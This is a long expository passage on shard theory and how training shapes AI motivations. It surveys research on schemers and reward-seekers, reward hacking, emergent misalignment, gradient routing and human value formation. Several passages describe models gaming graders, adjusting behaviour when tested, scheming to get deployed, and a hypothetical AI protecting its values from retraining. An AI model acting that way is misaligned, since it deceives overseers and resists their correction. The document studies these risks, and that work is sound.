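In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motives would help a model to survive its training. They argue that a pattern of computation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. They imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second network. Three different kinds of agent could earn the maximum. A *fitness-seeking* agent seeks reward, or something closely tied to being kept in use. A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as power, and scores well so that its developers will deploy it. A *kludge* has several drives whose strengths happen to balance, perhaps one for passing correct tests, one for passing faulty tests and one for raising the second network's score.

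Shard theory would lead one to expect the kludge. Kludges, reward-seekers and schemers all earn the same reward, so a high score is no evidence for any of them. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore look to other influences. A general motive works even in an unfamiliar task for which a kludge has no drive, so varied training should favour reward-seekers and schemers. This resembles Chan's objection to Turner. However, developers may use only a handful of graders, and then one drive for each would be enough. Specific drives are also quicker to act on, because the model does not have to work out what will be rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris's example of a drive limited to one context is an Anthropic model that hacked when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation.

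Mallen and Shlegeris share Turner's doubt that training finds the best possible behaviour. Many models probably finish training without having tried certain hacks that would have earned reward. If a model is caught attempting a hack early, it may never discover a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that if such accidents largely determine a model's motives, their approach will not help much in predicting those motives. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen added that the approach's most important omission was how a model's own reflection affects what it wants. The analysis favours neither proxies nor reward-seeking, but it shows that Turner's forecast cannot rest on what reward selects for.

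Developers also select models by inspecting them before release. They can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, which a reward-seeker should accept, exposing itself, while a schemer has reason to refuse. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued on these grounds that o3's open pursuit of the hint suggested a simple interest in immediate reward. The reply was that a schemer might have behaved the same way, because developers had not yet penalized this behavior and in practice would not retrain a model or delay its release over it. By May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

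Christiano, who had objected in 2022 that rewards are seldom accurate, returned to the problem in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He opened by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He also said that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

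In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control after that. His warning does not assume that models value reward for its own sake, so it is compatible with the 2022 claim. A model with many learned drives that closely track its grading could game its tests just as well as one that valued reward itself.

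## Whether training can produce chosen values that last

OpenAI presumably did not intend o3 to side with its grader, but shard theory can help with alignment only if developers can choose a drive in advance, train it into an agent, and keep it there as the agent grows more capable. In 2022, Turner described how someone might do this for an AI that values diamonds. He picked diamonds because they avoid the complexity of human values, and he allowed the AI to kill everyone as long as it then made a great many diamonds. He expected many of the details to be wrong but thought the outline would work for some foreseeable design choices.

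### Training an AI to value diamonds

A large network first learns to predict data that feature diamonds more often than usual, so that it acquires an ordinary concept of a diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.

Next, developers use a policy-gradient method to reward the robot for approaching diamonds. These updates could equally strengthen a drive towards gems or shiny things, so the developers also replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or something white and shiny, and penalize the robot for approaching. Among the concepts the network already has, "diamond" is then one of the few that separate the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. The robot has not yet learned about its training, so it cannot fake the right behaviour to protect some other drive.

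The tasks then get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning chess games and solving real mazes. Each ends with a diamond and a reward. Playing chess may create a drive to win games, but the diamond drive is useful in every task, so Turner expects it to strengthen the most. The developers also offer the robot gambles, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This pushes it towards wanting as many diamonds as possible.

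Eventually the AI understands how training changes it. It then has a reason to prevent updates that would weaken its main drive, just as the raspberry-collecting agent has a reason to avoid the blueberry. It can test changes on copies of itself and return to a saved version if its values drift.

By then the AI also has drives for power, reward, games and human approval, and its drives sometimes interfere with one another. It might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred elsewhere, when it could have acquired the hundred first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. Removing such waste serves all of the drives, so Turner expects the AI to rewrite itself around one consistent utility function that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

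The plan depends on training shaping the diamond drive predictably, and on the drive surviving until the AI can protect it. Turner thought researchers could check how the drive forms in weak systems, long before anyone built a dangerous one. He was less sure that the drive would survive. For instance, an AI that has always thought of itself as a robot might discover that it is a program running on a server farm, and it is unclear what a drive to be near diamonds would then make it do.

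### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He doubted that such training would produce a clever AI. He argued that a robot that only has to approach diamonds never learns to think. Once its tasks require thought, he said, the reward will also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that chess and mazes already require thought, and that imitation would supply many of the skills, while reinforcement would teach the AI when to use each one. He agreed that the AI would acquire other drives, which his plan allows.

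Soares also expected the robot to pick up several values close to the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds regardless of how many exist. Turner asked why these would replace a diamond drive rather than just accompany it. But he named a badly formed diamond drive as one of the main ways the plan could fail, and hoped that fairly simple measures would prevent it.

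Their sharpest disagreement was about what happens when the AI reflects on its conflicting drives. Soares observed that people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could resolve it by caring more about distant people or by caring less about near ones. People who reflect also do not always side with their stronger feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease on reflection.

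Turner answered that an AI that chooses actions mainly by how many diamonds they will produce would not adopt a utility function that leads to none. That follows only if the diamond drive is in control when the AI starts to reflect, which Soares doubted. Turner still called the worry a live one, but he thought a drive is most at risk when it directly opposes other strong drives, as enjoying mockery opposes kindness. A drive to make diamonds would mostly compete with the others for materials and energy, which the AI could divide among them.

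One commenter thought reflection would favour whichever drives are most closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do science or to seek power, because the AI reflects by planning. A person who craves ice cream whenever she sees it treats the craving as something to plan around, rather than concluding that eating ice cream is morally valuable. A reflective AI might treat its desire for diamonds the same way. Another commenter suggested training the AI while it reflects, by rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. But by then it might understand its training well enough to give that answer for other reasons.

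Soares also complained that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had posed it to learn how to aim a mind at exactly one thing, and he argued that a plan that yields some diamonds along with many other things would teach little about that. Turner replied that a pure maximizer was the wrong target. He compared his plan to advising someone to use deep learning for image recognition, which is good advice even though it does not explain how the resulting network works.

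The commenters also argued about a human parallel. One asked whether people will stop having children as they become cleverer, just because they have separate drives for sex and for protecting children. Another replied that birth rates already fall as education and income rise, and that fertility below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. The first commenter answered that most people in rich countries still have children, whereas MIRI expects an AI to end up not caring at all about the goal its designers intended. Both could be right about people. Turner would accept a similarly partial result with diamonds, but Soares would not.

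### Failure modes and "magic"

An AI that values diamonds would be no use, so the plan eventually has to work for something people want. In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Thomas Kwa, who had brainstormed with Udell for an hour, considered a plan in which researchers would first work out in small models how reward schedules shape behaviour. They would then use what they learned to make a powerful model *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people modify it. Finally, they would scale the model up to superintelligence and let its values settle.

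Kwa and Udell described ways every step could fail. What researchers learn from small models may not hold for large ones. A drive that responds to particular sights, such as a person asking for help, may never become active in a world that looks very different. The drives behind corrigibility may lose influence if they stop becoming more capable while other drives continue to. Training can also overwrite any drive that does not resist change, which is a problem for corrigibility because a corrigible agent is supposed to accept change. Even if every step succeeds, the resulting agent could be useless. If a powerful planner shares control with a drive that vetoes plans against people's interests, fewer plans may pass the veto as the planner gets stronger.

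Kwa concluded that these problems were not clearly easier than inner and outer alignment. Turner repeated his objection to dividing alignment in that way. He was also wary of recasting his ideas as a debate about corrigibility, on which people had already taken sides. Kwa then narrowed his claim, saying that Turner's approach is not clearly much easier if the inner/outer division is as sound as Hubinger thinks. He also agreed that he had not explained concretely how anyone would instil corrigibility. Turner's brief reply did not address most of the listed failures.

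The post *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* originally claimed in its title that the plan "requires magic", meaning steps that nobody yet knows how to take. One is choosing the curriculum. If the tasks are too simple, the agent can learn them without any concept of people. If they become hard too quickly, it may learn a crude substitute for that concept. Similarly, a beginner who plays chess only against the strongest program, with a reward for each captured piece, will learn to trade pieces rather than to win. Another step is getting the agent to start protecting its values at the right time. If it starts too early, it will lock in simple ones, and if it starts too late, it may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

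Turner objected that most readers would take the title to mean that the plan was impossible, and the author changed it. Turner also pointed out that he had raised many of the same questions himself. He argued that values might form so robustly that the obvious choices would work, in which case the plan could succeed without anyone knowing beforehand that it would.

The author granted this possibility but replied that any plan works only for some range of choices, and that people who do not understand the problem will make some choices outside that range. With ten independent choices and an 80% chance of getting each one right, developers would get all ten right about 11% of the time. The author was asking whether anyone could responsibly try the plan, whereas Turner was addressing whether it would work. The author therefore called for experiments on how different curricula affect what agents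 learn.

### The same training, different goals

Researchers have since done some of these experiments. One question is how much an agent's final values depend on the order and accidents of its training (*path dependence*). In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) revisited the agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem.

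In the images the agents receive, yellow combines a red signal and a green one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. The researchers think that agents relying on the green signal go to the green line and appear to care about lines, while agents relying on the red signal go to the gem and appear to care about yellow. To check this, they had agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line. Someone who studied only one agent could easily have misjudged its goal.

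Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers of a leading language model can't train 512 copies to check whether the one they release is a similar outlier.

These results count against the simplest version of the claim that designers can shape values through the reward schedule, because the same schedule produced different goals. Turner's plan would partly address this by showing the robot green lines and yellow gems during training and taking away reward when it approached the wrong ones. But the designers would have to anticipate every confusion, and few people would think of this one without examining the colour signals.

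### Predicting values from training history

Brown and Young found more regularity in their maze agents. Their model, which adds up an agent's values for an object's colour and shape, treats each stage of training as raising the values of the goal's features until they reach a fixed total. Leaving out a correction for how noticeable each feature is, the rule is approximately

w′ = w + [(T − φ·w) / |φ|²] φ.

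Here w is the list of values before the stage and w′ is the list after it. The list φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The product φ·w is the goal's current total value, T is the target for that total in training, and |φ|² is the number of features in the goal, which is two.

Suppose T is 4 and the agent starts with no preferences. Training on a red cross gives red and crosses a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the goal already has a value of 2 because it is a cross, so black and crosses gain only 1 each. The agent ends up with values of 3 for crosses, 2 for red and 1 for black. It therefore prefers a red cross, worth 5, to the black cross it was last rewarded for reaching, worth 4. Reversing the two stages would reverse the preference.

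The real agents showed the same tendencies. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature grew stronger and kept the new feature from gaining as much as it would have alone. With the correction, the model needed only 57 constants to describe 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The order of the stages mattered less overall than the example suggests. A version of the model that left out order did almost as well, while one that used only the last stage did clearly worse.

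This is good evidence that designers can predict values from rewards, at least in a small world. It also fits Turner's expectation that an early diamond drive would crowd out its rivals by earning the reward that would otherwise strengthen them. But an early drive towards shiny things would crowd out a diamond drive in the same way. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so they could not directly measure the kind of variation Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

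The two studies give mixed evidence on path dependence. An agent's history matters a great deal, the order of its stages matters somewhat, and chance determines which of several goals an agent learns if training never distinguished between them. Chan had noticed that chance also affects a network's methods. Small networks that learned from identical data to add numbers as if on a clock face did so using waves of several frequencies. The frequencies differed between networks, as did the number of frequencies, which ranged from three to five.

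### Choosing where a drive forms

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, working with Turner, developed a technique that aims to let designers choose where in a network a drive forms, which would reduce the need to predict it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that chosen examples affect only a chosen part of the network. The network still computes its output as usual, because the method restricts only learning.

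In one test, the researchers confined what a language model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its activations at several layers. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that number, although the researchers had not applied the method to them. They call this *absorption*. Because of it, developers may not need to label every relevant example, as they would to remove unwanted material from the training data.

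The researchers also trained an agent to visit two kinds of squares, called Diamond and Ghost, in a small grid world, and routed the learning about each to a separate module. Removing the Ghost module steered the agent towards Diamond squares, even when the researchers had labelled only 1% of the training data. Methods that supervised only the agent's behaviour did worse. A follow-up, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), extends this work on reinforcement learning.

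This agent has the kind of separable drives that researchers looked for in the cheese-seeking maze agent and did not clearly find. But its designers put them there, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces shards. The experiment may be more useful than such evidence, because its technique would work whether or not shard theory is true. The technique's main limitation is that designers must know beforehand which behaviour they want to separate, and in a more capable agent the wanted and unwanted behaviour may rely on many of the same skills.

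### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task, in ways the designers didn't intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The resulting model gave malicious advice and argued that AIs should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not occur when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security.

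The experiment used finetuning on written examples, not reinforcement learning, but misconduct can spread in much the same way after a model learns to hack its rewards. A simple reading of shard theory would predict something narrower, such as a drive to write unsafe code that is active only when the model is coding. A defender could answer that training reinforced a general malice already involved in writing the flawed code. That is possible, but shard theory gives no way to tell in advance whether training will strengthen the narrow drive or the general one. Context does matter in at least some cases, since Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only with particular triggers.

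A rival account traces a language model's values mainly to pretraining. To predict text by millions of people, a model has to learn how characters of many kinds behave. Later training mostly selects which of these characters the assistant will be.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability to the assistant being a careful helper, 4% to it being a careless coder and 1% to it being a saboteur. Suppose also that these characters would write a particular piece of flawed code without comment 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. By Bayes' theorem, one such example lowers the probability of the careful helper to about 12% and raises that of the saboteur to about 63%. Saboteurs also give bad advice about health and politics, so the model's behavior changes well beyond coding. If the user had asked for the flaw for a class, a careful helper would have written it too, and the example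 would hardly change the probabilities.

The account explains both why the misconduct spreads and why the classroom request prevents it, although finetuning does not literally apply Bayes' theorem. It also has some direct support. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they called a "toxic persona", and steering this feature could increase or reduce the misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported that adding documents about misbehaving AIs to the pretraining text made models behave worse later, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs made them behave better.

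Under both accounts, a model's behaviour depends on context, but the implications for developers differ. If reinforcement builds values, developers should pay attention to what they reward. If it mostly selects a character, they should also consider what kind of character would have earned the reward and which characters appear in the pretraining text. Turner's diamond plan would not show which account is right, because his robot starts by imitating people who want diamonds. o3's preference for its grader grew during reinforcement learning, which is harder to explain by selection alone, though a model could have learned from pretraining to act like a student who studies the examiner.

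### Competition and merging

Turner expects an AI to protect the chosen drive if training does produce it. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* offers nihilism as a counterexample, since philosophically inclined teenagers sometimes reason themselves out of caring about anything, though Larsen notes that the phase soon ends.

A drive can also lose its influence without anyone removing it. According to Chan's fifth thesis, drives that pursue goals strategically eventually take control from those that only react. Someone who wants to stay healthy may avoid walking past a sweet shop, so her craving for sweets is rarely active and reward rarely strengthens it. In Chan's toy model of this process, each drive has a score, and the agent follows one drive at a time, with probabilities given by the same exponential rule as in the example of the baby and the juice. If two drives have scores of 1 each, each wins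 half the time. If one rises to 4 and the other stays at 1, the stronger one wins with a probability of

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 95%.

The weaker drive is exactly as strong as before, but it now wins only 5% of the time.

The model shows only how one drive could take over, and it gives no advantage to the drive that the designers chose. If the scores change as weights do under REINFORCE, the leading drive gains less from each win as winning becomes more certain. When its chance of winning is 95%, the same reward raises its score only a tenth as much as it did at 50%. The model also assumes that the two drives always compete, but a weak drive that is the only one active in some rare situation will keep control there, however strong the other becomes elsewhere.

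Chan was unsure whether drives would struggle for control or gradually merge. Turner's diamond-maker merges its drives through a compromise that keeps something of each. In a 2023 essay, Richard Ngo described a less reassuring process, *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A utilitarian does this when she reinterprets her loyalty to friends and her dislike of lying as ways to increase total welfare, then gives up whatever parts of them don't fit.

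Turner's AI might have separate drives to see diamonds, to be near them and to produce them. It could systematize these into a desire for there to be many diamonds, as its designers hoped. It could also settle on orderly arrangements of carbon, or on durable and valuable objects, and fill the world with something other than diamonds. The AI would believe that it now understood better what it had wanted all along, so this could happen without a rival drive defeating the original ones. Turner argues that a diamond drive would reject plans that yield no diamonds, but this would do little to prevent the change, because the AI's idea of what it is protecting would be different.

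Kwa's account of his own concern for animals also fits this process better than it fits a struggle between drives. He attributes the concern partly to its status in his culture and partly to noticing that animal suffering resembles human suffering, which he already cared about. He also spent a month as a vegan and decided he trusted his moral intuitions more once he no longer associated animals with food.

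In the discussion under *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant wrote that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but expected smarter and more reflective models to become maximizers, or to pursue reward, by default. Another wondered whether this was an objection, since the theory already holds that strategic drives take over. If they do, shard theory may describe only a stage in an agent's development, and the safety of the final agent would depend on which drive took over.

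### An unsettled bet about a stronger maze agent

The maze agent could be used to test whether greater capability leads to a single goal. Commenting on the team's statistics, a reader argued that the network was too weak to show how smarter agents decide, and predicted that slightly better training would produce a pure cheese-seeker. Turner replied that the network was more than large enough. A version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had also learned to reach the cheese every time in training.

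The reader proposed training DreamerV3, a model-based method whose policy does not search through possible futures when it runs, on the same task. The original network reached the cheese about 69% of the time. The reader was willing to bet at even odds that Dreamer would reach it more than 90% of the time, and gave it a 20% chance of exceeding 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. He offered to read up on the method and quote odds, but the two did not agree on terms in the discussion, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

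The reader also expected the single-goal view to become the better predictor of agents' behaviour in general, at or below human-level ability. Turner offered to bet against this too, saying that drives predicted even GPT-4's behaviour better than a single goal did. He stressed that an agent with many drives can still choose by thinking about consequences, and need not search for whatever best serves one fixed objective. This makes the general bet hard to judge, because skilful planning would not be evidence for either side. The Dreamer experiment would have a clear result, but it would change both the learning method and the agent's ability, so either change could explain a success.

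### Measuring coherence

More recent studies have tried to measure how coherent language models' preferences are. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of hypothetical outcomes, then checked whether a single list of scores could account for each model's choices. The scores fit the choices of larger models better. Larger models were less likely, for example, to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

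Consistent preferences do not show that an agent has reconciled its drives, even if they look like progress towards a single utility function. A single list of scores also fit Brown and Young's maze agents well, and those are tiny networks that have never reflected on anything. A model's answers about hypothetical outcomes may not match how it acts during a task.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures the consistency of models' mistakes. It divides error into two parts:

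error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers average 10. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

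An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal would mostly make consistent errors. The study found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer, even after it controlled for task difficulty. In an artificial test, inconsistency (variance) came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. These results agree with Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess" theory, which holds that the more intelligent an entity is, the less it tends to behave as though it had a single goal.

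The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still fail at random when it tries to bring one about. Neither tests shard theory directly. A model that answers the same question a hundred times is in much the same context each time, so a drive active only in that context would produce consistent errors, which would count as bias. A better test of whether drives merge would compare a model's choices across many contexts at successive stages of training. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on o3, but they tracked only its preference for pleasing one authority over another, mostly on coding tasks.

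## Evidence from human genetics and psychology

Pope and Turner started with humans when they developed shard theory, and the last of Chan's nine theses is that the theory describes human values well. Geneticists and psychologists studied human values long before anyone looked for values in neural networks, so there is plenty of evidence to check this claim against.

### Three assumptions about the brain

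Shard theory assumes that the brain starts out mostly random and learns both by prediction (*self-supervised learning*) and from inborn rewards. The assumption of randomness mainly concerns the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles much of perception and planning. Pope and Turner think that genes set the cortex's large-scale layout but leave its fine wiring more or less random, so a person has to learn most of what it ends up computing.

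The evidence for reinforcement is old and strong. Rishika Bose recounts some of it in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), written for a course on AI alignment. Rats with an electrode in a particular part of the brain pressed a lever to switch it on until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water even when close to death.

Critics mostly attack the first assumption. One argument for it is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. A commenter under Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) estimated that the genome can hold about a billion bits, and the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum about a million times as much. This rules out a complete wiring list but not a large stock of inborn circuits, because a short program can generate a large and specific structure. Spiders, for example, spin webs with little or no learning. Researchers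 have also compressed artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and found that the restored networks, before any training, could perform almost as well as fully trained ones.

### Why genes might not reach learned concepts

Turner made a different argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree somewhere in its network, but nobody knows before training where or in what form. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are.

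Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. People learn the concept of death, and it probably involves different neurons in different people, so genes can't build a circuit that fires exactly when a person is thinking about death. The same goes for thoughts about family, status or being cheated. But genes can attach a circuit to the nerve cells of the retina, whose position is predictable, and so reward a baby for seeing something like a face.

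Turner cites people born blind as evidence against the idea that each concept forms in roughly the same place in everyone. Blind people's brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet they still care about others. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but there are other ways to find a concept. One commenter suggested that genes could in effect store a few rough pictures of trees and later connect to whichever neurons respond most strongly to them.

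Another commenter pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows whatever large thing is moving nearby, which is nearly always a parent, and learns what that parent looks like. If a person or a glider is moving nearby, the chick follows that instead. Pope and Turner accept that imprinting happens, but reply that the chick's inborn detector responds to something visible and never has to locate a learned concept.

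A third critic argued that old circuits for regulating the body solve the problem. In the critic's example, seeing a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off an inborn fear reaction, the observer's cortex learns to predict that reaction, and the observer then plans to avoid such encounters. Turner expected some of this to happen but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

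Turner has become less sure that genes lack access to several interesting mental events. On TurnTrout, he put the probability that they have access at 8%, lowered it to 3% in August 2022, and raised it to 30% in October 2024. He raised it because of gradient routing, a technique that confines what a network learns to a chosen part of it. If engineers can do that, he reasoned, genes might do something similar in the cortex.

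### Miller's critique

Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account of human values and argued that behaviour genetics had already refuted its first assumption. He relied on estimates of *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes.

| What researchers measured | Heritability Miller cites |
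|---|---|
| Average over 17,804 human traits, from studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins | 0.49 |
| Political values | About 0.4 |
| The "Big Five" personality traits | About 0.4 |
| Intelligence in infancy | About 0.2 |
| Intelligence in adulthood | About 0.8 |
| Behaviour of non-human animals, average | 0.24 |

Many of these estimates come from comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually share a home. If r stands for the correlation between twins on some trait, a standard estimate is

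heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins).

If a questionnaire on politics gives correlations of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.4. The shared home accounts for the other 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation. The remaining 0.4 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, from friends and illnesses to misread questions. This calculation assumes that the effects of genes simply add up. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes doubts that this is true for adult personality.

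Heritability describes differences within one population, not how a trait develops. Genes build feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because nearly everyone who lacks a foot lost it in an accident. Conversely, playing basketball is probably heritable because height is. A heritable trait can also change greatly when conditions change. Average height in Japan rose by three to four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War, according to *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021).

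Moore and Shenk (2016) conclude in *The heritability fallacy* that heritability estimates are of little value except in very rare cases. That goes too far for Byrnes, who finds twin studies compelling and uses them to predict what someone will be like as an adult. But Moore and Shenk are right on the point at issue, because a heritability of 0.4 for political values shows that genes influence those values, not that any gene or inborn circuit contains the idea of a political party.

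Miller also objected that if Turner were right that genes can't build a fear of death because they can't "scan" a finished brain, they couldn't build a spine or a heart either. Pope replied that the argument concerns how an inborn circuit could find a concept that the brain has yet to learn, which growing a spine doesn't require.

### Turner's reply and what could refute it

Turner answers the heritability figures by analogy with mathematical ability. It is heritable, but our ancestors were never selected for doing mathematics, so he infers that nobody is born with circuits for it. Genes might instead affect how readily certain regions of the cortex learn, or how their random wiring starts out. He expects heritable biases to work similarly. Inherited differences in reward circuitry would also make values heritable, since a child who finds company more rewarding will probably grow up to value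 it more.

Fear of snakes shows how a learned fear might still be heritable. People seem to be born paying more attention to snakes, and then to learn to fear them in the ordinary way. The hearts of infants aged six to nine months slow more when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, which is a sign of attention rather than fear. Psychologists once thought that a special mechanism made people learn to fear snakes faster than other things, but the evidence for that has not held up, according to a review quoted by a reader of Byrnes's essay. If people differ genetically in how much attention they pay to snakes, the phobia will be heritable even though every sufferer learned it.

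Heritability often rises with age, which Miller considered the opposite of what shard theory implies. Byrnes used similar reasoning to explain the rise. Someone whose reward circuits would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't hold those ideas before coming across them. Adults have met more people and read more than children, so more of them have found whatever suits their inborn tastes. Inborn rewards can also change with age, as they do at puberty.

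The reply is plausible, but it makes heritability almost useless as a test of shard theory. Pope said he would have guessed that genes explain about 50% of the variation in a typical trait, and that the theory probably excludes only extreme genetic determinism. An estimate of 20% or 80% would therefore also have been consistent with the theory.

More specific findings could test shard theory. One commenter proposed looking for a gene whose only effect is to change how people think about a single abstract matter, such as seeking power. By contrast, a gene that changed reward or learning should affect many values at once. The equivalent finding from twin studies would be that identical twins raised apart in very different cultures agree about one learned subject far more closely than their temperaments and abilities predict. It would be hard to show that the effect was so narrow. In 2022, Miller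 agreed that there were not yet good genome-wide studies of political, religious and moral values.

Adoption studies are an easier test to run. If parents' rewards shape their children's values, unrelated children raised in one home should resemble each other more than strangers do. Miller reports that the shared home typically has a negligible effect. This is harder for shard theory to explain than the heritability figures, because it suggests that people end up with much the same values under quite different patterns of praise and punishment. The theory could still be right, since siblings have different friends and experiences, and most studies compare homes within a single culture. But the result is evidence against the hope, in Chan's seventh thesis, that whoever sets the rewards can reliably choose the values. Byrnes notes that parents may be a poor guide to what AI developers can do,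 because parents have no direct access to a child's reward circuits, while developers can write an AI's reward function themselves.

Some drives also seem to appear without any suitable history of reward. A reader of the September 2022 essay mentioned animals that care for their first young as soon as they give birth, and salt-starved rats that are drawn to signs of extremely salty water. The answer conceded that inborn circuits predict both better than shard theory does. Another reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy. That answer began "I don't know" and then speculated about imitation and the unpleasantness of ending up alone.

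### Inborn reactions

Byrnes gives the reward circuits a larger role than Pope and Turner do. He objects to their calling the circuits "crude" and guesses that a full description would take thousands of lines of computer code, though describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. He says nobody has a gene for liking a particular river, but genes probably contribute to the sense of beauty that makes it attractive, and a first kiss on its bank would add to the attraction.

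This version of the theory explains the hard cases better, because the genome can supply a reaction while learning determines what the reaction is directed at. But it predicts less until someone works out what the reactions are. One commenter observed that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else without acquiring the same concern for others. If a difference in inborn rewards explains this, ordinary kindness depends heavily on rewards that nobody has identified.

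### Reasoning, language and culture

Bose objects on psychological grounds that conditioning, in which reward or punishment changes behaviour, is only one of several kinds of human learning. It is the kind that shard theory describes best. In a 2016 experiment, people searched for circles of certain colours, some of which earned money. The colours that had earned money then caught their attention, especially in people who released more dopamine. Shard theory predicts this kind of contextual pull.

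But people also direct their attention from the top down, according to what they have decided to do. Someone on a diet may reach for juice, remember the diet and take water instead. If she has heard that dieting is bad for her mental health, she may change her mind again. Conscious thought connects experiences from unrelated situations, so what people learn in one situation can alter their choices in any other. Bose concludes that value learning is less local than shard theory suggests, though she grants that conscious thought intervenes only occasionally.

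Pope and Turner can account for the dieter, because their theory allows shards that plan, and a plan to stay healthy can oppose a craving. They have more difficulty explaining how she came to value something because another person told her it was good. In *Tribal value acquisition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that expectations have only minor effects on what people perceive but very powerful effects on what they value. He distinguishes these expectations from the predictions that drive ordinary conditioning.

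Bose thinks most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. Another critic went further and argued that people learn most of their values through language, by absorbing associations between words much as a language model does when it predicts text. On this view, inborn drives give the words their initial meaning and society supplies the rest. Turner asked for examples. The September essay had left imitation and "cultural osmosis" for later.

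The influence of culture supports shard theory's claim that the cortex learns much of what it computes. In the 1960s, researchers tested people from 16 societies on an illusion in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion. The difference suggests that experience shapes even basic visual perception. But culture is a problem for the claim that reinforcement forms values. A child can learn her community's religion by listening and copying, perhaps without anyone needing to reward her. Pope and Turner could reply that she finds agreement with others rewarding, but they would have to show that she did so before she adopted the religion.

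### What a failure in humans would mean for AI

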